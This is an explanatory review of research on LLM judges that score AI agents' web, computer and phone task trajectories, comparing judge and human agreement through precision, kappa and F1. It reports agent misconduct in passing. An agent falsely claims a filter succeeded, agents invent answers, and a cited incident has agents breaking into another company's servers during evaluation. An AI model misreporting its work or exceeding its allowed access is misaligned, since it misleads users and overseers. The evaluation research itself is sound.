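# How well large language models' judgements of agent behaviour agree with human raters, and how calibration affects their use as rewards

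## What an LLM judge of behaviour does, and how its agreement with people is measured

A large language model (LLM) acting as a judge of behaviour is given a record of what an agent did over many steps and returns a verdict or a score. The agent may be a robot, a player in a video game, or another language model using a web browser. Researchers use the scores to compare agents, to select good attempts as training examples, and to reward agents in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to score higher. The judge replaces a person who would otherwise watch and rate each attempt, so it is usually tested by how often its verdict matches the person's. Many judges are vision-language models, which take in screenshots or video as well as text, and the term "LLM judge" includes them.

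### From a shopping task to a score

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,302 recorded web sessions collected to test judges. In one session, a web agent attempts almost exactly this task: buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon figure on the box. The task is sequential because it takes more than one click, and each action changes the page on which the agent must act next.

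The trajectory is the full record of the attempt. Lù and colleagues write it as o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is an observation of the browser (a screenshot plus a text outline of the page), each a is an action such as a click, and each r is the agent's written reason for that action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far, and in a web agent it is usually a language model. The reward is a number for the attempt, such as 1 if the agent bought the right box and 0 if it did not. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to make high-reward trajectories more likely.

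In the recorded attempt, the agent found a box of Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart, told the user what it had found and stopped without paying. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed the attempt and described the cereal as purchased. The attempt failed by the experts' standard because the user had asked the agent to buy the cereal. If the judge's verdict had been used as the reward, training would have taught the agent that putting an item in the cart was enough to complete a purchase task.

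Researchers use models as judges because the alternatives work poorly at scale. Most benchmarks for web agents score an attempt with a script, a short program written for one task to check the result. A script accepts only results that its author foresaw. For example, one task in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The script accepts only the exact string "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the right answer in a full sentence fails.

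Human raters don't have this problem, but they are slow. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathered step-by-step labels for 305 long computer tasks. Its annotators needed between 5 and 20 hours for each task, and more than 5,000 hours in total. A pass-or-fail judgement takes less time, but training produces too many attempts for experts to watch. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on about 6,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 96,000 trajectories in one run.

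### What a judge can report

An outcome judgement is a verdict on whether the agent achieved the goal. A process judgement is a verdict on how the agent acted along the way, either step by step or by sub-goal. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge, the Universal Verifier, that returns both. Its outcome verdict answers whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Its process score comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria that each carry a number of points:

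process score = points earned ÷ points available, over the criteria that apply

The last clause covers conditional instructions. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic. Once the judge knows what the shop had in stock, one of the two criteria drops out of both sums.

Outcome and process verdicts differ mostly when something in the environment blocks the agent. For example, an agent might find the right cereal, reach a login page for which it has no password, and report the problem. The Universal Verifier gives it full marks for process but fails it on outcome. Both verdicts are correct, because the agent made no mistake but the user didn't get the cereal.

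Wang and colleagues give two further reasons for wanting process judgements. First, in a task with nine sub-goals, an outcome check gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first sub-goal and an agent that fails at the ninth. Second, a capable agent can reach the right end state by a route that nobody would accept, and they cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation. Their annotators therefore answered up to four questions about every step: which sub-goal it targets, whether that sub-goal is feasible, whether the step makes progress on it, and whether the step completes it.

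Judges also differ in the form of their answer. Some give each trajectory an absolute score, such as pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, or a number between 0 and 1. Turning a grade or number into a verdict requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. NNetNav, an earlier system for training web agents, passes a trajectory that its judge grades 4 or 5 out of 5, while Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success. Other judges compare two trajectories and pick the better one. This avoids having to define what each grade means, but it doesn't show whether either agent completed the task.

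### The measures of agreement

Nearly every measure for pass-or-fail verdicts starts from the same table of counts. Take human labels as the reference and sort the trajectories into four groups: the human and the judge both pass, both fail, the judge alone passes (a false positive), or the judge alone fails (a false negative). Then:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all trajectories on which judge and human give the same verdict.
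- **True positive rate**, also called recall, is the share of human-passed trajectories that the judge passes.
- **False positive rate** is the share of human-failed trajectories that the judge passes.
- **Precision** is the share of judge-passed trajectories that the human passes.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many failures the judge passes. The false positive rate divides by the number of real failures, while precision divides by the total number of passes the judge gives, and the two can differ widely.

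Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for luck. Two raters who pass and fail trajectories at random will still agree some of the time, and they will agree often if both of them fail nearly everything. Write h for the share that the human passes and j for the share that the judge passes. Then:

chance agreement = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

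A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Ordering accuracy is the natural measure for comparisons and for finer scores. It is the share of trajectory pairs placed in a definite order by human raters that the judge places in the same order. Random guessing would get half of them right. A judge may also give both trajectories the same score, so reports of ordering accuracy need to state whether a tie counts as an error, counts as half a point or is excluded.

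### One judge at three success rates

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, meaning that it passes 80% of successful attempts and wrongly passes 10% of failed ones. It scores three batches of 1,000 trajectories, and both rates stay the same in each. The share of attempts that truly succeed is 50% in the first batch, 20% in the second and 5% in the third.

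| Attempts that truly succeed | Successes: passed / failed | Failures: passed / failed | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 / 100 | 50 / 450 | 85% | 89% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 160 / 40 | 80 / 720 | 88% | 67% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 40 / 10 | 95 / 855 | 89.5% | 30% | 0.39 |

As successes become rarer, the judge's accuracy rises slightly but its precision falls sharply. Precision falls because the judge wrongly passes 10% of failures, and there are now more failures. At a success rate of 5%, a batch of 1,000 produces 95 false positives and only 40 correctly passed successes. Accuracy rises because the judge is better at recognising failures (90%) than successes (80%), and the batch now consists almost entirely of failures.

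In the middle row, the human passes 20% of the trajectories and the judge passes 24% (160 plus 80 out of 1,000), so chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.656. Observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is 0.224 ÷ 0.344, or 0.65. In the bottom row, chance agreement rises to about 0.83, so an accuracy of 89.5% is not far above chance. A judge that failed every trajectory in that row would have an accuracy of 95% but a kappa of zero.

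The same numbers show what happens when somebody uses the judge to measure how good an agent is. It passes 45%, 24% and 13.5% of the three batches, where the true figures are 50%, 20% and 5%. So it slightly underrates the strong agent and makes the weak one look nearly three times as good as it is. Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the distortion:

true success rate = (share passed − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

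For the weakest agent this gives (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 5%. The correction works only if the error rates are the same as on the trajectories where people measured them, which is doubtful when the agent is new.

Ordering accuracy, by contrast, is 85% in all three batches. It measures how often the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. The judge orders a pair correctly when it passes the success and fails the failure, which happens with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. It reverses 2% of pairs and ties the remaining 26%. However, ordering accuracy does not help in choosing a cut-off. A judge that gave every failure 0.80 and every success 0.90 would order all pairs perfectly but, with a cut-off of 0.5, would pass every failure. Ordering accuracy also does not measure calibration, which concerns whether, for example, 80% of the trajectories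 with a score of 0.80 really succeed.

Real judges show the same pattern. Cui and colleagues compared eight judging methods with human labels on the trajectories of two agents. The tasks came from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a Linux desktop. By the benchmark's own scripts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 55.9% of the tasks and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, on 22.4%. All eight methods had higher accuracy but lower precision on the weaker agent. The simplest method, which uses only the task description and the final screenshot, had an accuracy of 73.8% on Claude and 79.8% on UI-TARS, while its precision fell from 85.7% to 68.4%.

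The two agents differ in more than their success rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of success rate. Still, a rough estimate from the published figures puts the simple judge's false positive rate at about a quarter on the strong agent's failures and about a tenth on the weak agent's. The judge passed a smaller share of the weak agent's failures, but its passes for that agent were less trustworthy because the agent failed so much more often.

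An agreement figure therefore means little without the success rate of the trajectories it was measured on. In Lù and colleagues' data, the expert-judged success rate ranges from 0% to 68.8%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. At 0%, any judge that passes a trajectory has zero precision, because every pass is a mistake. If one judge has 70% precision and another has 90%, but they were measured on different agents, those two numbers alone don't show which judge is better.

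### How far people agree with each other

People who watch the same trajectory also disagree, so a judge's rate of agreement with people is compared with the rate at which people agree with each other. If two experts agree on 80% of trajectories, a judge that agrees with one of them on 80% does about as well as the second expert.

| Source | What the raters judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
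| Lù and colleagues | success, one agent on WebArena | 89.3% | not given |
| Rosset and colleagues | outcome, 103 web tasks | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | process, the same tasks | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Wang and colleagues | which sub-goal a step targets | not given | 0.987 |
| Wang and colleagues | whether the step completes it | not given | 0.940 |
| Wang and colleagues | whether the step makes progress | not given | 0.869 |
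| Wang and colleagues | whether the sub-goal is feasible | not given | 0.847 |

The 89.3% agreement is not a human ceiling for the whole of AgentRewardBench, because the second annotator labelled only the GPT-4o agent's trajectories on WebArena, which is one of four agents on one of five benchmarks. As with the judge, how far this agreement exceeds chance depends on the success rate. Experts passed 42.3% of that agent's WebArena attempts. If both annotators passed about that share, 89.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.78. If each had passed only 10%, the same agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.41.

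Rosset and colleagues found much less agreement, on trajectories of a small web agent, Fara-7B. Their raters were contract annotators who had practised on ten examples, whereas the six annotators of Lù and colleagues research web agents, which may explain part of the gap. The contract annotators also agreed less about process than about outcome, because whether an agent's steps were reasonable leaves more room for opinion than whether the user got what they asked for. When they gave each trajectory a continuous process score, two raters' scores differed by 0.21 on average. That is enough to put many trajectories on opposite sides of a 0.8 cut-off even when the raters viewed them similarly.

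Wang and colleagues' labels are all process labels, and their kappas are far higher, so process is not always harder to agree on. Their agreement is probably higher because the questions were narrow. An annotator had a list of sub-goals and had to say which of them a click was aimed at, which left little room for disagreement. The annotators also had at least six months of experience with this kind of work and had passed tests on Linux and on the annotation procedure. The kappas measure agreement between each annotator's labels and those that an experienced reviewer made independently, before seeing the annotator's.

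Raters agreed less when they had to guess about something they could not see. A sub-goal that depends on a menu option may look impossible until someone opens the right sub-menu. Raters can also reasonably disagree about whether a step that adds both a feature and a bug to a program counts as progress. An overall "human ceiling" for a benchmark would average questions that people find trivial with questions on which they disagree.

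A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so human-human agreement is not a hard ceiling. Suppose two raters each give the right label with probability a, and their mistakes are independent and equally likely on successes and failures. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 89.3% of the time, a is about 0.94. A judge that made no mistakes would then match either rater about 94% of the time. Exceeding human-human agreement is easier still when the judge is compared with a majority vote or the result of a discussion, since both remove some individual mistakes.

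Assuming that raters make independent mistakes overstates their accuracy, though, because two raters will tend to miss the same easily overlooked details. They will then agree on a wrong label, and double labelling won't reveal the mistake.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Some of the evidence for shared human mistakes comes from the Universal Verifier's annotators. They first labelled each trajectory without seeing the judge's verdict, then read its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. They then changed 34 of the individual outcome labels (16.6%). Of these changes, 33 agreed with the judge (31 from success to failure and two from failure to success), and one went against it.

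One annotator described a task that asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 within several constraints. The annotator trusted the result because the agent had set all the right filters, but the filtered list showed a cheaper car. The judge helped to correct this error. Agreement between the judge and the annotators rose sharply once they had read its reasoning, but people also defer to confident written arguments, and the agreement figures alone don't show how much of the rise came from corrected errors and how much from persuasion. Labels that annotators revised after reading the judge's reasoning are therefore no longer an independent test of that judge.

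At the same time, raw agreement between annotators rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. This was also because the success rate had changed. So many labels had moved to failure that the agreement expected by chance rose from about 53% to about 63% (back-calculated from raw agreement and kappa), and raw agreement did not rise enough to offset this.

Rosset and colleagues also had an expert re-check 30 AgentRewardBench trajectories that the benchmark's annotators had labelled as successes. The expert rejected 8 of the 30 labels. In one case, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one that showed a mobile screenshot.

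That result supports only limited conclusions. The 30 trajectories were drawn at random, but only from high-quality successes in which the agent had stopped on its own within its step budget. A single expert checked them against the Universal Verifier's outcome guidelines, so some of the 8 disagreements may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. The sample is also small, and a 95% interval around 27% runs from about 14% to about 44%. Rosset and colleagues call the 27% a false positive rate, but it is a share of the trajectories that humans passed, which makes it one minus the precision of the human labels. The expert did not re-check any labelled failures, so the exercise gives no estimate of what share of real failures the annotators passed or what share of real successes they missed.

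Still, even a modest error rate in the reference labels changes a judge's score. If the expert was right about all 8, a faultless judge would have a measured true positive rate of only 73%, because it would pass 22 of those 30 trajectories. A judge that repeated all the annotators' mistakes would score 100%.

Scripts wrongly reject successful attempts, whereas human raters overlook failures. In AgentRewardBench, the official scripts passed only 55.9% of the attempts that experts passed, though experts agreed with 83.8% of the scripts' passes. These errors can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, the scripts gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, a higher success rate than the GPT-4o agent (29.5% against 25.6%), but experts who watched the same attempts put GPT-4o ahead (42.3% against 33.3%).

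Cui and colleagues audited the scripts of OSWorld-Verified in a similar way. They first re-examined every trajectory the scripts had passed and found no mistakes. Then two annotators, both researchers in the field, reviewed the trajectories the scripts had failed. Among Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts, one annotator found 37 wrongly rejected successes and the other found 35; 34 of these were the same.

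The causes were ordinary. In one task, the agent had to switch Chrome to Korean. It did so with a typed command, but the script was written for a change made through the menus. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of permitted names, although "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" were. In a third, the agent had to add a column to a table that had columns A and B. It put the new column in D, but the script checked only C.

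Cui and colleagues report 89.5% agreement between their two annotators. This is close to the 89.3% from AgentRewardBench only by coincidence. The 89.5% is a Jaccard coefficient, which divides the 34 trajectories that both annotators flagged by the 38 that at least one flagged, so it leaves out the trajectories that both left as failures. Across all of the roughly 159 attempts that the scripts had rejected, the two gave the same verdict on about 97%. Agreement between the same annotators on the same trajectories can therefore be reported as 89.5% or 97%, depending on the formula.

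Counting the 34 shared finds as successes raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 55.9% to about 65%. A faultless judge scored against the uncorrected scripts would have a precision of about 86%, because 34 of its 236 passes would count as errors. When Cui and colleagues replaced the scripts' labels with human labels, measured precision rose for all eight judging methods on both agents. The precision of their own method rose from 79.2% to 94.0% on the stronger agent's trajectories and from 61.9% to 88.5% on the weaker agent's.

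## Agreement on web and computer tasks

In 2024, Pan and colleagues had four early judges of web agents score a GPT-4 agent's attempts at WebArena tasks. Lù and colleagues report that the best judge agreed with the benchmark's scripts 80.6% of the time. Scripts reject many successful attempts, though, so this figure doesn't show how well the judge agreed with people.

The developers of WebVoyager, a web agent and benchmark from the same year, did compare its judge with human raters. The judge used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and received the screenshots of an attempt and the agent's final answer. On 300 tasks it agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. According to Rosset and colleagues, that equalled the agreement among the raters. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, used this judge when they reported success on nearly 90%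 of WebVoyager's tasks.

### Judges passed too much, and scripts too little

AgentRewardBench, published in April 2025, used expert judgements as the reference instead of scripts. It collected 1,302 trajectories from four agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (tasks that depend on images), AssistantBench (questions about the open web), WorkArena (office software) and WorkArena++ (longer tasks in the same software). Twelve LLM judges scored 1,106 of the trajectories, and experts judged about 27% of those successful.

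| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with a text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, rebuilt on GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with a text outline of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, with a text outline of the final page | 61.5% | 86.1% |
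| NNetNav's judge, on Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision. The published figures imply that the best judge passed about 350 trajectories, about 105 of which the experts had failed. The scripts made this mistake less often, in about 30 of roughly 200 passes, but they also rejected many real successes.

The GPT-4o judge had a precision of 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, but it wrongly passed about 20% of failures on VisualWebArena and only about 6% on WorkArena++. Agents succeeded on so few WorkArena++ tasks (between 9% and 18%, depending on the agent) that a few mistakes made up a large share of the judge's passes. On WorkArena, where more than half of the attempts succeeded, the judge wrongly passed about 7% of failures and had a precision of 94.6%. It was most lenient on WebArena, where it passed about 24% of failures.

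Across all five benchmarks, this judge overstated every agent's success rate, but by very different amounts. It gave the Llama agent 17.5% where experts gave 17.0%, and the Qwen agent 31.7% where experts gave 22.3%. It therefore placed the Qwen agent less than 4 points behind the GPT-4o agent, instead of the 9 points that experts found. The scripts understated all four agents' success rates, and gave the GPT-4o agent 16.3%, just over half the experts' 31.3%.

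### How the judges went wrong

Lù and colleagues read through cases that GPT-4o had misjudged and found four kinds of error. They don't report how common each one was.

In some cases the agent misread the screen and the judge repeated the mistake. In one task, the correct product was in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this item was in the second row. The judge had no screenshot and accepted this description.

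In other cases, the agent wrongly stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. An agent on WorkArena++ tried several times to filter a list by an ID number, failed each time, and then wrote that the filter was in place. The judge repeated this claim in its own reasoning and marked the attempt as successful.

The judge also missed details of the instruction. For example, it concluded that the agent had bought the cereal, when the agent had left it in the cart and had not claimed to have bought it.

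Finally, the judge sometimes misinterpreted what an action did. An agent asked for the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh brought the answer up on the screen, but then used the command that declares a task impossible. The judge passed the attempt based on the travel time in the screenshot, although the user never received an answer.

The first two kinds of error occur because these judges received the agent's actions and stated reasons at every step but were shown only the last page. For most of what happened earlier, their main evidence was the agent's own account. Even a better model couldn't check that account against the earlier pages without screenshots of them.

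Judges did even worse on side effects. The experts also marked whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause unintended changes, such as buying products the user had not requested. The judges' precision on this question ranged from 6.6% to 14.1%. GPT-4o, given the page outline, had a precision of 7.7% and a recall of 91.7%, which implies that it reported side effects in roughly 860 of the 1,106 trajectories, while the experts found them in about 72. A judge that reported side effects in every trajectory would have had almost the same precision, about 6.5%.

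The same judge did better on another question about process, whether the agent had got stuck repeating itself. This happened in about half the trajectories, and the judge detected it with a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 96.9%. Repetition is visible in a list of actions, but recognising a side effect requires information about what the action changed and whether the user would mind.

### Giving the judge better evidence

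In the same month, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued in *An Illusion of Progress?* that the judges were using the wrong evidence. WebVoyager's judge relied on final answers, which agents often make up, and was given so many screenshots that it missed the important ones. Pan and colleagues' judge received only the last screenshot. Xue and colleagues therefore built WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, and then gives a verdict based on the relevant screenshots and the list of actions, without using the agent's final answer.

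One test of how well a language model's judgements agree with human raters used Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Six agents attempted the tasks. At least two people labelled each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. The agents' success rates ranged from 28.0% to 61.3%.

| Judge | Agreement with people, on GPT-4o | Agreement with people, on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | 73.9% | 78.7% |
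| Pan and colleagues' | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% |

A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with people about 61% of the time, so the differences in agreement matter more than they may seem to. For WebJudge on o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, the published success rates imply a kappa between 0.65 and 0.74 for each agent. WebJudge's agreement with people also fell less on long attempts. OpenAI's Operator agent often produced more than 100 screenshots, and the two older judges agreed with people much less as its attempts grew longer.

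Xue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick out the relevant screenshots, and this version of WebJudge had the highest agreement, at 87.0%. However, its training data included trajectories from three of the six agents. On the other three, it averaged 86.0% agreement, compared with 84.1% for the o4-mini version.

WebJudge also exceeded the 70% limit on precision on AgentRewardBench. Its precision was 73.7% with the same version of GPT-4o that Lù and colleagues had used, and 82.0% with o4-mini. The o4-mini figure is close to the scripts' 83.8%, but o4-mini reached its higher precision largely by being strict, and it rejected successes almost as often as the scripts did. Its recall on WebArena works out to roughly 58%, against 53.8% for the scripts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts on WebArena, it reported a success rate of 33.3%, while the experts found 55.1%.

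### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research published the Universal Verifier, which tried to be strict without rejecting so many successful trajectories. It searches for the most relevant screenshots separately for each criterion in its rubric. They tested it on CUAVerifierBench, which they built from 246 trajectories of the small web agent Fara-7B.

In-house experts labelled 140 of these trajectories, on tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark. They passed about 58% and failed the remaining 59. Contract annotators from Browserbase labelled the other 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and ended up passing about 17%. The table gives the results for outcome judgements. The false negative rate is the share of human-passed trajectories that the judge fails.

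| Judge and model | In-house set: kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate | Browserbase set: kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
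| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets. Its kappa of 0.64 on the in-house set, shown in the table, is an average of three runs, and its best runs came close to 0.7. Repeated runs with identical prompts varied between 0.64 and 0.71, so small differences in kappa mean little.

The near-zero false positive rate also calls for some caution. With only 59 failures, a judge that makes no mistakes on them could still have a true false positive rate of about 5%. The lead author also developed the verifier on the in-house set, over 32 rounds of changes in three weeks, and the in-house experts labelled the set using the guidelines on which the verifier is based. A high score on this set therefore shows that the verifier applies its developers' standard.

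The table's figures for the Browserbase set use labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning, so the set is not the independent test it should have been. Against the labels annotators gave beforehand, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39. It rejected 62% of the attempts they had passed, but accepted only 5% of those they had failed.

Rosset and colleagues claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this doesn't hold for outcome judgements on the blind labels, which two annotators gave before seeing the verifier's output. The annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with each other, and the verifier's agreement with their labels was lower. Some of the gap reflects human oversights that the verifier caught, but nobody has measured how much. The claim looks better supported for process judgements, where the verifier's kappa with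 the blind labels was 0.43 and the annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.36 and 0.45, depending on how they gave the score.

### How much of the gain came from the newer model

The rival judges originally ran on older models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, while the Universal Verifier ran on GPT-5.2. Rosset and colleagues reran the rivals on GPT-5.2 and concluded that the verifier's advantage came from its design. The kappas support this conclusion, but the false positive rates do not.

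On the in-house set, moving WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate from 45% to 10%, and the Universal Verifier lowered the rate further to 1%. The new model therefore accounts for about four fifths of the total drop, but only 0.12 of the 0.33 improvement in kappa, or a bit over a third.

The reverse comparison supports the same conclusion. When Rosset and colleagues ran their own verifier on GPT-4o, its false positive rate was 36%, not much better than WebVoyager's 45% on the same model, but its kappa was 0.53, compared with WebVoyager's 0.31. On o4-mini, the verifier had a false positive rate of 15% and a kappa of 0.59, compared with 22% and 0.44 for WebJudge.

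GPT-5.2 seems to be a strict judge in any design. In WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, it rejected many real successes, and WebJudge's kappa on the in-house set fell. In the Universal Verifier, it accepted more of them. The model's strictness and the Universal Verifier's design are both useful, but a developer who uses the design with a cheaper model shouldn't expect a false positive rate near zero.

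### Why a judge with 85% agreement can pass 45% of failures

WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85.3% of its original tasks but only 67% of Rosset and colleagues' in-house set, where it passed 45% of the failures. The judge did worse on the in-house set, and the drop isn't explained by a difference in how often attempts succeeded. A judge that passes many failures can still have high agreement if most attempts succeed, but a kappa of 0.70 at 85.3% agreement implies that only about half of the original attempts did, perhaps 57%, which is almost the same share as in the in-house set. If half of the judge's original mistakes were failures it passed, its false positive rate on those tasks was about 17%.

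One likely reason is that the original tasks were easy. They covered only 15 websites, and Xue and colleagues found that a simple agent that searched Google and opened one result could complete 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The same agent completed 22% of the tasks it tried on Online-Mind2Web. Tasks that need only a quick lookup have few steps where an error could go unnoticed.

Agreement probably also depends on which agent is being judged. WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer but not its full list of actions, so agents that make things up can mislead it, and Fara-7B often makes things up. By the Universal Verifier's own count, Fara-7B made 1.08 errors of invention or contradiction per trajectory on WebTailBench, compared with 0.50 for an agent running on GPT-5.

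The human standard also changed. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, annotators fail an attempt if the agent states a fact that no screenshot supports or adds something unrequested to the user's cart. An annotator in 2024 might well have passed an attempt with either error.

WebJudge, running on o4-mini, agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts in Xue and colleagues' study but on 64% in the Browserbase set. Both sets used Online-Mind2Web tasks, so the difference must come mainly from the agents and the labels. The Browserbase labels had already moved towards the Universal Verifier's verdicts, which made its competitors look worse. No study has varied the agents and the labelling standard separately, so we can't tell which mattered more.

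A judge's rate of agreement with human raters on one agent doesn't transfer to a new agent. This is a problem in training, where the agent changes constantly.

### Phone agents and a simple judge

Newer results on phone agents are better, and cast some doubt on the value of elaborate designs. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 trajectories from four agents on Android phones, covering 68 apps. Nine graduate students labelled the trajectories, with two to four students assigned to each. They judged 52.8% of the trajectories successful, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

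The study ran six judging methods on five models each. Five methods came from earlier benchmarks, including AgentRewardBench. The sixth, a deliberately simple one, gives the model the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the attempt, then prompts it for a verdict. Accuracy across the 30 combinations ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The simple method with Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, followed by the same method with GPT-5-mini at 90.8%. With successes and failures this balanced, an accuracy of 90.9% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8.

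Across all 30 combinations of method and model, the method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the model 21%. Two weak methods produced most of the method's effect, and without them the method explained 11% and the model 49%. These results suggest that showing a good recent model enough of the screenshots is sufficient to reach most of the achievable accuracy, at least on phones. They don't refute Rosset and colleagues, because the Universal Verifier wasn't among the methods tested.

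The models also made opposite mistakes on the trajectories that Wang, Gu and colleagues examined, which were those that at least four of the five older methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 of these, and in 30 the judges had rejected a success, most often because they relied too heavily on the final screen and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, and in 71 the judges had passed a failure. Typically the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as the word "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. Only 22 trajectories appeared in both groups, so most of these errors were specific to one model rather than due to the cases being hard.

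Precision turned out to be a poor guide to which judge would rank agents correctly. Across the 30 combinations, its correlation with ranking quality was 0.00. The correlation for F1 was 0.90, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A very strict judge can have excellent precision but reject so many successes that its verdicts no longer distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one.

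In *iOSWorld* (2026), another benchmark for phone agents, four annotators graded 128 trajectories of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, and five alternative judges rescored them. Most pairs of judges had an agreement score between 0.74 and 0.90, but pairs that included GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 to 0.74. *iOSWorld* also checked whether judges favour agents from their own model family, using 32 trajectories of GPT-5.4 Mini. A Gemini judge, with a kappa of 0.66, agreed with people slightly more than the OpenAI judge did, but 32 trajectories are too few to establish a bias.

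The highest agreement figure comes from *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents respect a user's personal preferences. Its rubric-based judge matched human verdicts on 97 of 100 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.94. Only one person labelled each trajectory, so there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare this with. The judge and the annotators also used the same list of criteria for each task, which settles many questions people would otherwise disagree on.

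Some of the judges' errors come from missing evidence. AgentRewardBench's annotators, unlike its judges, could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' study, 7 of the 48 shared errors on GPT-5-mini involved changes that the screenshots didn't show. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use images and software tools in a simulated environment, pairs an LLM judge with a program that can detect such changes. The program compares the changes an attempt made to the environment's data with those the task requires, while the judge uses a rubric to assess whether the agent completed the task correctly.

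### Judging each step

All of these results concern whole attempts or lists of criteria. OSWorld-Pro (September 2026) instead evaluated every step of long computer tasks, asking judges the same four questions that human annotators had answered about each step. The tasks have 9.2 sub-goals on average, and the data contain 67,264 human labels.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge the full trajectory in a single request, and a request could contain hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests this large. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors, so the study can't show how they compare.

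The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so both answers count equally even when one is rare. People called the sub-goal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would be right 84.7% of the time. But its macro-F1 would be only 46, the average of about 92 for "feasible" and 0 for "infeasible".

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models tested, when it reasons as long as possible before answering and when it doesn't reason at all.

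| Question about the step | Human | Sol, maximum reasoning | Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| Is the sub-goal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 |
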